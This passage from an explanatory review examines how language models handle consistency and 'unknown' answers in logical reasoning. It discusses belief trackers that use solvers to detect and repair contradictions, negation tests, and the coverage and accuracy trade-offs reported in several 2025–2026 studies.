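| EntailmentBank | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OBQA | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

BeliefBank's accuracy rose much more than REFLEX's, probably because BeliefBank's rules brought in outside knowledge, while REFLEX worked with what the model already believed. If those beliefs are wrong, restoring consistency can spread the error. In one case, the model correctly answered no to the claim that river deltas always provide fresh water. But it was also confident that a delta is a reservoir and that a reservoir could always provide fresh water, so the solver changed the correct answer to agree with those two beliefs.

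REFLEX requires exactly one of a statement and its negation to be true. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines negation consistency in the same way. Its example of a failure is a version of Llama 2 that answered "true" both to whether an albatross is an organism and to whether it is not. The definition requires that the two statements are not both true and that at least one of them is. Both requirements apply to facts about the world, but only the first applies to questions about what some premises entail.

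With weights, a NO to W with strength 0.6 stays in the record as a weak claim. Stronger conflicting claims override it, but otherwise it still counts. If the model answers UNKNOWN instead, the tracker loses the information that the model leaned towards NO. Weights can't leave a question open, though, because the solver labels every sentence true or false. Given a file with only the two premises, it would still call P true or false, however weak the model's confidence.

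### Forced choices about right and wrong

Forced answers remain a problem in more recent models. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, put 14 moral dilemmas to 16 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model had to agree or disagree with a proposal that someone should, or should not, do something. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. Commercial models from US companies agreed 40 per cent of the time with the proposal that he should rob the store, but disagreed 98 per cent of the time with the proposal that he should *not*.

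Across all the dilemmas, four small open-weight models agreed with about 24 per cent of the positive proposals and about 23 per cent of the negated ones. If a tracker recorded each disagreement as the opposite claim, at least half of the pairs would clash. The instability didn't shrink when Elkins and Chun removed the randomness from the models' output, so these clashes don't come from the random answers that the formula assumes. The small models seem inclined to disagree with whatever they read.

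Disagreeing with both proposals can be coherent, since an action may be permissible without being required. But in a sample of 198 responses, human coders found only one that took this position.

The coders' work also gives a rough idea of how much an UNKNOWN option would have helped. Elkins and Chun had counted a response as support for the action if the model agreed with the positive proposal or disagreed with the negated one. Of 102 such responses in the sample, the coders judged that 39 didn't really support the action:

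- 8 were uncertain or said that it depends.
- 5 refused the question.
- 1 called the action permissible but not required.
- 25 opposed the action.

A third answer might have given the first 14 a proper place. It would have done little for the other 25, where the model gave one verdict and then argued for the opposite. (The format required the verdict before the reasoning, which may have made this more common.)

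Even when a model abstains, a tracker may fail to record it. Elkins and Chun tried GPT-4o-mini in place of the human coders. It chose the same label as the coders 81 per cent of the time, but it never used the labels for uncertainty and refusal. A tracker that relied on such a model to sort free-text replies would record UNKNOWNs as YES or NO.

### Empty consistency

A model that answers UNKNOWN to everything is perfectly consistent, so a benchmark that scored consistency alone would rank it first. Mohammad and Hasan (2026) argue in *Coherence Under Commitment* that this happens in practice. An earlier workshop version, *Commitment-Aware Axiomatic Coherence*, makes the same objection and uses the same method on four open models.

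The method asks two questions about each conclusion φ (the Greek letter phi). One asks whether the premises entail φ and the other whether they entail ¬φ, and the only permitted replies are YES and NO. Mohammad and Hasan don't have the model write its reply. They read off the probabilities it assigns to YES and to NO and scale them so that the two add up to 1. Write p(φ) for the resulting probability of YES to the first question and p(¬φ) for YES to the second. From these they calculate two scores:

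- The commitment score is c = p(φ) + p(¬φ), which lies between 0 and 2.
- The violation is max(0, c − 1), the amount by which c exceeds 1.

Consistent premises can't entail both φ and ¬φ, so the two probabilities should never add up to more than 1. A simple rule then turns them into a three-way answer. The answer is TRUE if p(φ) is at least 0.60 and exceeds p(¬φ) by at least 0.10, FALSE if the same holds the other way round, and UNCERTAIN in all other cases. UNCERTAIN plays the part of UNKNOWN. Some invented cases show how the scores behave:

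| p(φ) | p(¬φ) | c | Violation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0 | TRUE |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0 | UNKNOWN |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | UNKNOWN |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.65 | 0.65 | TRUE |
| 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.73 | 0.73 | UNKNOWN |

In the fourth row, a tracker would record only φ and detect no contradiction, although the model affirmed both φ and ¬φ. In the last row, the UNKNOWN comes from a model that affirmed both almost equally. The third row has c = 1 and no violation, which Mohammad and Hasan describe as the best combination of the two scores, yet the model hasn't committed to anything. So c alone is a poor measure of commitment, and the coverage and accuracy figures they also report matter more.

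They ran the method on 204 examples from FOLIO, a set of logic problems that comes with a negated version of each conclusion.

| Model | Mean c | Mean violation | Examples with a violation | Coverage | Accuracy when answering | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.115 | 0.025 | 6.4% | 7.4% | 80.0% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.674 | 0.166 | 46.1% | 30.9% | 50.8% | 40.2% |
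| Phi-2 | 1.164 | 0.195 | 78.9% | 41.7% | 56.5% | 44.1% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.698 | 0.698 | 100% | 79.4% | 34.6% | 34.3% |

Qwen2.5-3B violates the rule far less than the other models, but it gives a definite answer to only about 15 of the 204 examples. TinyLlama answers most of them and violates the rule on every one. The two models have nearly the same overall accuracy. On a second set of 304 logic problems, the four models ranked in the same order.

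Mohammad and Hasan describe this as a frontier between coherence and commitment that no model can avoid. Part of this is true by definition, because they calculate the violation from c. A low c therefore guarantees a low violation, and every example falls on the same bent line. The experimental finding is each model's position on that line.

### Does a low commitment score mean evasion?

Mohammad and Hasan call Qwen2.5-3B's behaviour evasion, but they asked the model two questions about entailment and told it that NO means "not entailed". So if φ is underdetermined, the correct answer to both questions is NO, and c should be 0. Of the 204 examples, 62 have an underdetermined conclusion, so a model that made no mistakes would have a mean c of 142/204, or about 0.70, rather than 1.

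Mohammad and Hasan don't always keep to this reading. In one of their examples, the premises are that some students study every night and that Maria is a student, and the conclusion is that Maria studies every night. They expect an ideal model to assign "moderate probability to both" answers. That would be sensible if the question were whether Maria studies every night, but if the question is whether the premises entail that she does, a firm NO to both versions is better.

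A low c also doesn't indicate hesitation. On average, Qwen2.5-3B gives YES a probability of about 0.06 per question and NO about 0.94, while TinyLlama gives YES about 0.85. It may be more accurate to say that Qwen2.5-3B answers NO to nearly everything and TinyLlama answers YES to nearly everything. The small models in the moral dilemmas also leaned towards disagreement.

Measuring coverage separately for each correct label can test whether a model uses "unknown" to evade questions. A model that abstains for good reasons would answer the TRUE and FALSE examples and abstain only on the underdetermined ones.

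| Model | Coverage, TRUE (80 examples) | Coverage, FALSE (62) | Coverage, underdetermined (62) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.3% | 8.1% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 33.8% | 35.5% | 17.7% |
| Phi-2 | 46.3% | 45.2% | 27.4% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 85.0% | 82.3% | 82.3% |

Qwen2.5-3B abstains on more than nine in ten of the examples that the premises settle, so Mohammad and Hasan are right that its consistency means almost nothing. But Phi-2 and the smaller Qwen model abstain noticeably more often when abstaining is correct than when it is not, so a low c from either of them gives some information about the premises.

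It is unclear how far this applies to other models, because these four are tiny by current standards, with between 1 and 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and can barely do the task. Answering TRUE to every example would give an accuracy of 39 per cent, and two of the four models score below that.

Mohammad and Hasan also suggest that larger models learn to hedge, because coverage fell by 23.5 percentage points from the 1.5-billion to the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. After reviewers objected that one family of models wasn't enough, Mohammad and Hasan added two Llama models and reported a similar drop from 1 to 8 billion parameters. But the figures for the smaller Llama model can't all be right. If c exceeded 1 on 82.1 per cent of the examples and the mean violation was 0.284, then the mean c must be at least 0.821 + 0.284 = 1.105, but they report 0.841. The Qwen2.5-3B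 figures have a smaller discrepancy. The model's overall accuracy implies 78 correct answers, while 12 correct definite answers and all 62 underdetermined examples would make only 74. These errors are far too small to explain the broad contrast between Qwen2.5-3B and TinyLlama, but the claim that larger models learn to hedge needs better evidence.

### What to report beside consistency

Return to the invoice file with the fact M added. The correct answers are UNKNOWN to P and YES to M and W. Here are four models whose answers are all satisfiable:

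| Answers to P, M, W | Coverage | Accuracy when answering | Affirmed of what follows (M and W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNKNOWN, UNKNOWN, UNKNOWN | 0 of 3 | none to score | 0 of 2 |
| UNKNOWN, YES, UNKNOWN | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| YES, YES, YES | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| UNKNOWN, YES, YES | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Consistency doesn't distinguish between the models, and none of the other columns is enough by itself. The third model has full coverage because it guessed about P. The second is always right when it answers because it tried only the easiest question. The last column, closure, is the same for the third model as for the fourth, which is right throughout. Only accuracy and closure together distinguish the fourth model from the rest.

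When a question has no premises, a model that answers UNKNOWN to every question about the world passes a closure test as easily as a consistency test, because nothing of interest follows from an empty record. Coverage is then the only one of these measures that shows the abstentions directly.

Some existing consistency scores come close to measuring closure. BeliefBank and REFLEX take the rules whose condition the system believes and report the share whose conclusion it also believes. With only two labels, not believing the conclusion is the same as denying it, but with a third, the researcher has to decide how to count UNKNOWN. Cheng and colleagues mention that Macaw said yes to "Is a magpie a bird?" and "Does a bird have wings?" but no to "Does a magpie have wings?". If it had answered UNKNOWN to the last question, only a score that counts UNKNOWN as a failure would show the mistake.

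Comparing UNKNOWN with random deletion would show whether it does more than reduce commitment. A researcher could ask a model the same questions with and without the UNKNOWN option, then randomly delete answers from the yes/no-only set until both sets have the same number of yes/no answers. If the answers given with UNKNOWN are consistent more often, the model tends to abstain where a yes or no would have caused an inconsistency. None of the experiments above makes this comparison.

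The closest evidence comes from Mohammad and Hasan's trials with different thresholds, which change how readily the rule returns UNKNOWN while the model's probabilities stay the same. Replacing answers with UNKNOWN at random would leave accuracy when answering roughly unchanged. Phi-2's accuracy instead rose from 48.7 to 75.0 per cent between the loosest threshold and the strictest, while its coverage fell from 58.3 to 13.7 per cent. The strictest threshold removed about 54 of 61 wrong answers, but also about 37 of 58 right ones. For TinyLlama, the extra UNKNOWNs made little difference to accuracy when answering, which rose only from 33.3 to 37.7 per cent.

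The same trials show why models should be compared at equal coverage. At the standard setting, Qwen2.5-3B is right 80.0 per cent of the time when it answers and Phi-2 56.5 per cent, but Phi-2 answers more than five times as many examples. With the loosest rule for Qwen2.5-3B and the strictest for Phi-2, each model answers about 13 to 14 per cent of the examples. Qwen2.5-3B is then right 70.4 per cent of the time and Phi-2 75.0 per cent. Qwen2.5-3B's large lead disappears, but Phi-2's lead means little because each model gave fewer than 30 answers.

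## What happens when a belief tracker follows this rule over many questions?

Salla and colleagues' tracker applies the no-literal rule to sets of related questions. When it finds a contradiction, it prompts the model for a repair, which often changes an answer to UNKNOWN.

### From answer to record

For each question, the tracker goes through these steps:

1. The model reads the file and the question and gives a label.
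2. In a further call, the model turns its label into a commitment, or writes "NONE" if the label was UNKNOWN.
3. A solver tests whether the belief state is still satisfiable. If it is, the tracker moves on to the next question.
4. If it isn't, the solver returns an unsatisfiable core, a selection of the commitments that already contradicts the premises.
5. The model sees the file, the question and the core, and proposes a repair. It may change the latest label, keep the label but weaken its commitment, or withdraw earlier commitments in the core.
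6. The solver tests the repair. After two failed attempts, the tracker drops the latest commitment and changes the label to UNKNOWN.

If several repairs work, the tracker chooses the one that withdraws the fewest earlier commitments. It breaks ties by choosing a repair that keeps the latest label, and any remaining ties by choosing the repair with the simplest commitment.

All this requires someone to translate the file into logic. *Foundations of Global Consistency Checking with Noisy LLM Oracles* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) studies the harder case in which the facts stay in ordinary language and an error-prone language model has to judge whether they are consistent.

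### A repair on the invoice file

Suppose the file holds only the two rules, P → M and M → W, and the model answers three questions:

| Question | Answer | Added to the record | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: was the invoice paid? | YES | P | satisfiable |
| M: did the shipment leave on Monday? | UNKNOWN | nothing | satisfiable |
| W: did it arrive by Wednesday? | NO | ¬W | unsatisfiable |

The core consists of P and ¬W. The model could resolve the conflict by changing its answer about W to UNKNOWN, changing it to YES, or keeping the NO and withdrawing P. The tracker's preferences rule out withdrawing P. The other two repairs both change the latest label, so the tracker selects the one with the simpler commitment, which is UNKNOWN because it carries no commitment.

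The record now holds only P. The correct answer to all three questions is UNKNOWN, so the repair has corrected W but left the wrong YES to P in place. If the tracker had asked about W first, the record would have kept ¬W, and P would have become UNKNOWN.

Changing the latest answer to UNKNOWN always resolves the contradiction and withdraws no earlier commitment. Whenever the model proposes this change, it therefore ranks above any repair that withdraws an earlier commitment, and the tracker keeps the earlier answer. Salla and colleagues give an example that doesn't fit this ranking. A model answers that two meetings can overlap and, three questions later, that the room's capacity is respected, which the overlap would make impossible. Their tracker changes the earlier answer to UNKNOWN, although the stated preferences favour changing the later one.

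### Which answers does a contradiction prove wrong?

These repairs don't use all the information a contradiction provides. A correct YES or NO follows from the premises, so it is true in every situation that fits the record, and adding it can't cause a contradiction. So if the translation into logic is right, the answer that triggers a contradiction is always wrong.

Running the solver once more, on only the premises and this answer, finds the correct label. If the premises and the answer contradict each other, the premises entail the opposite answer. For example, if the file also contains M and the model answers NO to W, the correct answer is YES, so a repair to UNKNOWN replaces one wrong label with another. If the premises and the answer are satisfiable together, the premises leave the proposition open and UNKNOWN is correct.

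The earlier answers in the core are wrong too if the core is minimal, meaning that no smaller selection of its commitments contradicts the premises. Take a minimal core with at least two commitments:

1. If the premises entailed one of them, the others would contradict the premises without it, and the core wouldn't be minimal.
2. If the premises ruled one of them out, that commitment would be a core by itself, and again the larger core wouldn't be minimal.
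3. So the premises leave every proposition in the core open, and the correct label for each is UNKNOWN.

In the invoice example, the right repair is to change both P and W to UNKNOWN. Preferring earlier commitments makes sense for someone revising beliefs about the world, but here it keeps answers that the solver has just shown to be unsupported.

None of this applies to questions about the world, where a correct answer can clash with a false one.

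### The benchmark and the scores

Salla and colleagues wrote 390 case files. Of these, 120 are relational puzzles, 100 concern times and capacities, 80 concern rules such as access policies, and 90 have information deliberately left out. The files come with 2,450 sets of related questions, with an average of 5.1 questions per set.

The main score is the share of question sets whose final record is satisfiable. Revision cost is the average number of commitments that someone would have to change to make a record satisfiable. F1 on UNKNOWN is the F1 score for that label alone. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1, with time relative to the first row:

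| Method | Accuracy | F1 on UNKNOWN | Satisfiable sets | Revision cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each question separately | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 1.9 | 1.00 |
| With written reasoning | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 1.7 | 1.16 |
| Majority vote of 20 samples | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 1.6 | 2.75 |
| Tracker, check only | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.6 | 1.30 |
| Tracker, check and repair | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.3 | 1.55 |

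Written reasoning and voting make individual answers more accurate, but they do little for consistency because the model still answers each question separately. They also make the model slightly worse at using UNKNOWN. The tracker with repair is nearly as accurate as voting and takes a little over half the time. For the other four models in this comparison, the share of satisfiable sets rose from 0.46–0.55 to 0.88–0.92.

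Most of the gain comes from checking each answer and falling back to UNKNOWN, the simplest part of the method. This raised the share of satisfiable sets, averaged over the five models, from 0.52 without a solver to 0.84. Asking the model to retry its label without showing it the core raised the share to 0.88, and showing it the core raised it to 0.91. Accuracy rose from 0.77 to 0.81 across the four versions. The gain from showing the core may be little more than noise, because the test split contains only a tenth of the case files and the scores have no error margins.

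Two related projects report gains of very different sizes. *LogicVault* describes a tracker that also shows the model a minimal core, and reports 78 per cent fewer contradictions across six models and 500 scenarios. *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* tested eighteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The most consistent, GPT-4.1, answered 83.0 per cent of the questions correctly but was consistent on only 46.7 per cent of the question sets. The paper's repair method, which finds contradictions with a language-based check instead of a solver, improved consistency by an average of 6.6 percentage points. A method without a solver can't guarantee that a repaired record is satisfiable, which probably explains much of the difference.

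Besides checking, Salla and colleagues' solver could find every label directly with two runs if given formal versions of the file and the question, which the benchmark includes. The only errors would then come from the translation. A tracker has a clearer advantage when only part of a file has a translation. A proposition that contradicts part of the file also contradicts the whole, but the rest of the file may settle a proposition that one part leaves open.

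### Does the tracker simply abstain more?

Salla and colleagues say it doesn't. In a second comparison, they report how often two models answered UNKNOWN:

| Model | Method | UNKNOWN | Satisfiable sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | no tracker | 18% | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | check only | 19% | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | check and repair | 18% | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | no tracker | 17% | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | check only | 17% | 0.88 |
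| Qwen2.5-72B | check and repair | 16% | 0.95 |

The check-only rows are hard to believe. Without repair, the tracker can make a set satisfiable only by changing at least one answer to UNKNOWN. In both models, 30 more sets in every hundred became satisfiable. A hundred sets contain about 510 questions, so the share of UNKNOWN should have risen by at least about 6 percentage points, but the table shows rises of 1 and 0. Perhaps the table counts the labels the model first gave, before the fallback changed them. Salla and colleagues also write that on the files with missing information, the method helps mainly by turning overconfident answers into UNKNOWN, which adds abstentions.

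An answer that triggers a contradiction is always wrong, so replacing it with UNKNOWN cannot lower accuracy. With the check alone, DeepSeek-R1's F1 on UNKNOWN rose from 0.60 to 0.69, which suggests that many of the replacements were right. But its accuracy rose by only 2 points, although at least 6% of its answers must have changed. Most of the changed answers were therefore probably still wrong, because the premises entailed the opposite of the original answer and the label should have been flipped.

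### Numbers that don't agree

The two comparisons also report different baseline results for the same models. Without the tracker, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy is 0.80 in the main comparison and 0.68 in the comparison of UNKNOWN rates, while Qwen2.5-72B's is 0.79 and 0.65. With the check alone, DeepSeek-R1's revision cost is 0.6 in one and 1.8 in the other. The second comparison belongs to a lighter set of tests on eight models, so it may use different questions or settings, but Salla and colleagues don't explain the gap. The UNKNOWN rates appear only in the second comparison, so they may not apply to the headline result of 0.94.

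The paper's account of the labels is also inconsistent. It says that solvers verified all of them, but the detailed description mentions a solver check of only 50 case files and relies on agreement between three human annotators for the other 340. The solver confirmed the labels in all 50 files, which is reassuring, but a sample this small can't rule out errors in up to 6 per cent of the files.

A similar problem affects the audit of step 2, in which two people checked whether the model had translated its answers correctly. The text reports 8 failures in 100 cases, 25 from each domain, while the table reports 12 failures, with 40 cases per domain. Either way, about 92 per cent of the translations were right, so the discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion.

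Salla and colleagues' more important claim about the audit is that every failed translation led to a fallback to UNKNOWN. This is plausible when the solver can't read the formula. But one of the failures was an ambiguity over whether the answer affirmed or denied the proposition. If the model writes W where it should have written ¬W, the formula is still readable, so there are no grounds for the solver to reject it.

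### Why are some records still unsatisfiable?

If the tracker always falls back to UNKNOWN when repair fails, every record should end up satisfiable, and the score should be 1.00 even without repair. In the main comparison, however, the score was only 0.80 to 0.88 with the check alone and 0.88 to 0.94 with repair.

Salla and colleagues list three causes of failure: untranslatable questions, solver runs that exceed 30 seconds, and contradictions whose repair would withdraw more than three earlier commitments. The first two lead to UNKNOWN, which adds nothing to the record and so can't make it unsatisfiable. In the third case, the tracker gives up and the set counts against the score. It is unclear why a repair would ever need to withdraw that many commitments when dropping the latest one is enough.

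Wrong translations could explain the remaining failures. If the tracker checks its own translations but the final score uses the benchmark's reference formulas, a set that the tracker found satisfiable could fail the final test. If 93 per cent of translations are right and errors are independent, about 30 per cent of five-translation sets contain at least one error, which could account for the 6 to 12 per cent failure rate. This explanation relies on a guess about how the scoring worked.

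### Answers that break the record without contradicting it

A solver can check only what the tracker records. Kawada (2026), in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, studies a setting where the tracker records the user's requirements but not the model's answer. In each of 816 test problems, the user adds one to three requirements per turn over four to ten turns. After every turn, the model must return a complete schedule, seating plan or logic puzzle solution that meets all the requirements so far.

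After each turn, Kawada uses a solver to check whether the recorded requirements are satisfiable and whether the model's answer meets them. "Drift" means that the requirements are satisfiable but the answer does not meet them. In one example, the user puts Karen in seat 3 in the first turn, and the model moves her to seat 4 in the fourth. The requirements are still satisfiable, so checking only the requirements would not detect the drift.

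Kawada also tried a repair method. If the answer fails, the model gets up to two more attempts with a message about the problem, which includes a minimal core if the requirements contradict each other. The table gives the results over 5,672 turns per model:

| Model | Accuracy without repair | Accuracy with repair | Errors left | Errors with unsatisfiable requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2% | 30.0% | 3,970 | 0 |
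| Qwen3-32B | 28.9% | 38.2% | 3,504 | 66 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.8% | 68.7% | 1,775 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 52.1% | 62.7% | 2,117 | 2 |

All the other errors, 98 to 100 per cent of the total, are drift. This is almost inevitable because Kawada generated the problems so that the user's requirements never contradict each other, and a record of them can become unsatisfiable only if the program extracts a requirement wrongly. Contradictions were also rare during the repair attempts, so repair had few to remove.

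Salla and colleagues' tracker records the model's YES or NO, so the same mistake would show up as a contradiction. But the tracker would miss a contradiction in anything else the model writes, unless someone extracts a commitment from that text too. Suppose the record contains ¬W, and the model then drafts an email telling the customer that the shipment arrived on Tuesday. Without a commitment extracted from the email, the record stays satisfiable.

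Accuracy falls steeply as requirements accumulate, from 93 per cent in the first turn to 40 per cent in the tenth for gpt-oss-120b with repair. Kawada attributes drift to forgetting, but he also tested listing the recorded requirements in the prompt, so that the model didn't need to remember them, and this changed accuracy by between −3.0 and +2.5 percentage points compared with ordinary prompting. The main difficulty may be finding an arrangement that meets a dozen requirements at once. That would also explain why the models did worst on seating plans, where each person's place constrains the others.

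Models often failed to correct an answer after being told that it violated the record. After such a message, Qwen3-8B gave a correct answer 4 per cent of the time and gpt-oss-20b 33 per cent of the time. The message included the type of error but not the requirements that the answer broke, so a more specific message might work better.

### Consistent answers without a settled choice

A satisfiable record does not show that the model has one situation in mind and answers every question from it. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a guessing game to test whether a model does this. They gave a model ten numbers and told it to choose one secretly, and a second model tried to identify the number with yes/no questions. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the first model which number it had chosen.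 The original game then continued without this question.

GPT-4o's reported choice changed in 43 per cent of turns and at least once in every game, but a language model acting as judge found no contradictions in its yes/no answers. When the games used ten named things instead of numbers, the choice changed in 23 per cent of turns, again without contradictions. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its number in 38 per cent of turns and contradicted itself in 81 per cent of the number games.

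This result may occur because the model's choice appears nowhere in the conversation. Whenever someone asks for the number, the model may produce one that fits the answers so far, and early in the game several numbers usually fit. The choices became stable when the researchers included the chosen item in the conversation.

Luo and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, in two ways. One method penalised changes in the probabilities the model gave the ten candidates, and the other trained the model on its replies to the question about its choice.

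| Version | Turns with a changed choice | Games with contradictory answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37% | 100% |
| Trained for stable probabilities | 14% | 100% |
| Trained on its replies | 32% | 14% |

So a stable choice was neither necessary nor sufficient for consistent answers. A tracker that records only the answers can't detect whether the model has made a stable choice.

The percentages suggest that each model played only about 20 to 40 games, and many of these shared their opening turns. The result may also not apply well to questions about a file. A secret number depends only on the model's choice, whereas a file's premises stay in the prompt, where the model can consult them for every question.

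### When the file changes

A record can also go out of date. Suppose the file contains M, and the model correctly answers YES to M, YES to W and UNKNOWN to P. The firm then corrects the file: the shipment did *not* leave on Monday. The three old answers fare differently:

- The YES to M now contradicts the file, so the solver catches it.
- The YES to W has lost its support, but W is still possible, so the solver finds no contradiction.
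- The UNKNOWN to P is wrong too, because the file now entails ¬P, but the record contains nothing about P.

The tracker therefore has to ask all three questions again after the correction, or at least test each old label against the new premises.

Asking again helps only if the model can revise its answers correctly. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, tested this with two tasks in which the model must list every explanation that still fits the evidence. In one, the explanations are rules that could account for why some triples of numbers are labelled YES and others NO. In the other, they are possible faults in an electric circuit. For example, a current in the main wire rules out a dead battery and an open switch, which leaves four possible faults in the resistors.

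When one of these lists contains several explanations, each is still open, so the model doesn't need a separate UNKNOWN for it. Unlike a tracker's list of literals, these lists can also express that either depot A or depot B sent a parcel.

Xu and colleagues looked for three errors. A model may change a correct list when the new evidence adds nothing, fail to revise its list when the user corrects earlier evidence, or change its list because of an irrelevant remark, such as a confident but unsupported claim that one explanation is right. They ran each test three times and counted it as a failure if any of the three runs failed. The table gives failure rates for Qwen3.5-9B:

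| Task and error | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with advice | After training on the rule task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules: changes without reason | 47% | 49% | 6% |
| Rules: misses a correction | 60% | 69% | 8% |
| Rules: follows an irrelevant remark | 84% | 81% | 19% |
| Circuits: changes without reason | 43% | 47% | 20% |
| Circuits: misses a correction | 63% | 63% | 21% |
| Circuits: follows an irrelevant remark | 95% | 81% | 35% |

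The strict scoring makes the failure rates higher than they would be for a single run. If runs fail independently, a rate of 47 per cent corresponds to about 19 per cent per run. In a smaller pilot with 135 examples of the rule task that included irrelevant remarks, larger models did better, but GPT-5.2 failed on 20 per cent and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 32 per cent.

Longer conversations made the errors more common. Models changed correct lists more often as redundant evidence accumulated, and they missed corrections more often when many turns separated the correction from the original evidence. The prompt with advice told the model to keep track of valid evidence, drop whatever the user had corrected, and reconsider explanations it had ruled out earlier. This advice made little difference to Qwen3.5-9B's results and sometimes made them worse.

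Training worked much better. Xu and colleagues rewarded the model according to how much its list overlapped with the correct one, which a program can calculate exactly. Training on the rule task also reduced errors on circuits and made the model less likely to follow irrelevant remarks, although the training examples contained no such remarks.

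## When a model answers unknown, is the answer really undetermined?

When a model answers UNKNOWN to a question about given premises, the answer is warranted if and only if the premises entail neither the proposition nor its negation. Under the no-literal rule, the tracker treats warranted and unwarranted UNKNOWNs alike. If nobody has translated the premises into logic for a solver, the best evidence of whether an UNKNOWN is warranted comes from the model's other answers.

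### The negation test

The simplest check is to ask the model about not-H as well as H. If the premises entail one of them, they rule out the other, so the correct labels are YES for the one entailed and NO for the other. If the premises entail neither, the correct label for both is UNKNOWN.

Suppose the invoice file contains both rules and the fact M, so that the correct answer to W is YES. The model answers W and not-W in separate prompts. These are some of the possible results:

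| Answer to W | Answer to not-W | Negation test | Tracker records | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YES | NO | pass | W | satisfiable |
| UNKNOWN | NO | fail | W | satisfiable |
| YES | YES | fail | W and ¬W | contradiction |
| UNKNOWN | UNKNOWN | pass | nothing | satisfiable |
| NO | YES | pass | ¬W | contradiction |

Six of the nine possible pairs fail. A tracker would already catch two of them, YES/YES and NO/NO, because it would record a proposition and its negation. Each of the other four contains one UNKNOWN, so the satisfiability check can't detect the mismatch.

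A failure shows that at least one of the two answers is wrong, but not which one. A pass is only weak evidence that the answers are right, because two wrong answers can pass, as in the fourth row, and a model that always answers UNKNOWN passes every time.

The second question must also be a true negation of the first. The two proposals about robbing the store weren't negations of each other, because one can coherently reject both. Huang and colleagues avoid such problems by giving the model logical formulas and putting "NOT:" in front of a formula to negate it.

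### Re-examining an UNKNOWN

Huang and colleagues turned the negation test into a procedure for correcting unwarranted UNKNOWNs:

1. Ask for a label for H and, separately, for not-H. If the labels pass the test and aren't both UNKNOWN, accept them.
2. Ask again about each side that received UNKNOWN. If the model still answers UNKNOWN, it must name the missing premise.
3. If both sides now have definite labels that match, accept them. If only one side has a definite label, derive the other from it.
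4. If both are still UNKNOWN, ask two yes/no questions: do the premises entail H, and do they entail not-H? A YES to exactly one of them decides the label. Otherwise it stays UNKNOWN.
5. If both sides have definite labels that clash, ask the model to choose between them.

Step 4 uses the same pair of questions as Mohammad and Hasan's coherence test, so the model can still leave H open by answering NO to both.

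Huang and colleagues tested the procedure on 204 FOLIO examples, of which 69 are underdetermined. Mohammad and Hasan also used 204 examples, but 62 of theirs were underdetermined, so the two teams probably used different versions of the data. The table shows unwarranted UNKNOWNs as a share of the 135 examples that the premises settle. Its last column shows the number of underdetermined examples that received a YES or NO.

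| Model and method | Accuracy | Unwarranted UNKNOWNs | Coverage | Accuracy when answering | Wrongly resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one question | 63.7% | 41.5% | 42.6% | 79.3% | 8 |
| GPT-5.2, procedure | 68.1% | 36.3% | 46.1% | 83.0% | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, one question | 42.2% | 72.6% | 24.5% | 60.0% | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, procedure | 49.0% | 53.3% | 41.2% | 61.9% | 21 |

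The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the gain in accuracy are 1.5 to 7.4 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 3.4 to 10.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

For Claude, the procedure changed 34 answers, and the number of UNKNOWNs also fell by 34, so every change turned an UNKNOWN into a definite answer. The other figures imply that 22 of the new answers were right and 12 were wrong. In 8 of those 12 cases, UNKNOWN had been the correct answer. Accuracy clearly improved, but a tracker would now record 12 more false commitments.

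The baseline is unusually weak. Huang and colleagues let the models give only a label, with no written reasoning, and acknowledge that a more permissive prompt could change the results. The prompt also told the models not to use UNKNOWN for doubts about their own reasoning, but they evidently did so anyway. Answering UNKNOWN to everything would have scored 33.8 per cent, not far below Claude's 42.2. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced both models, so we can infer little about current models from these rates.

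It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the negation test rather than from asking more questions. The procedure averages between four and five calls per example, and Huang and colleagues didn't compare it with a majority vote over the same number of answers to the original question. An earlier three-call version without the yes/no questions left GPT-5.2's accuracy on 500 training examples at 63.2 per cent, so extra calls don't always raise accuracy.

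But just asking the same question again seems to have changed some answers. In one example, GPT-5.2 was asked whether the Picuris Mountains are in Texas, which the premises leave open. It answered FALSE under the single-question method but UNKNOWN in the first step of the procedure, which uses the same question and prompt. The procedure changed only 15 of GPT-5.2's answers in total, so a few such chance differences would matter.

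### Does offering UNKNOWN invite it?

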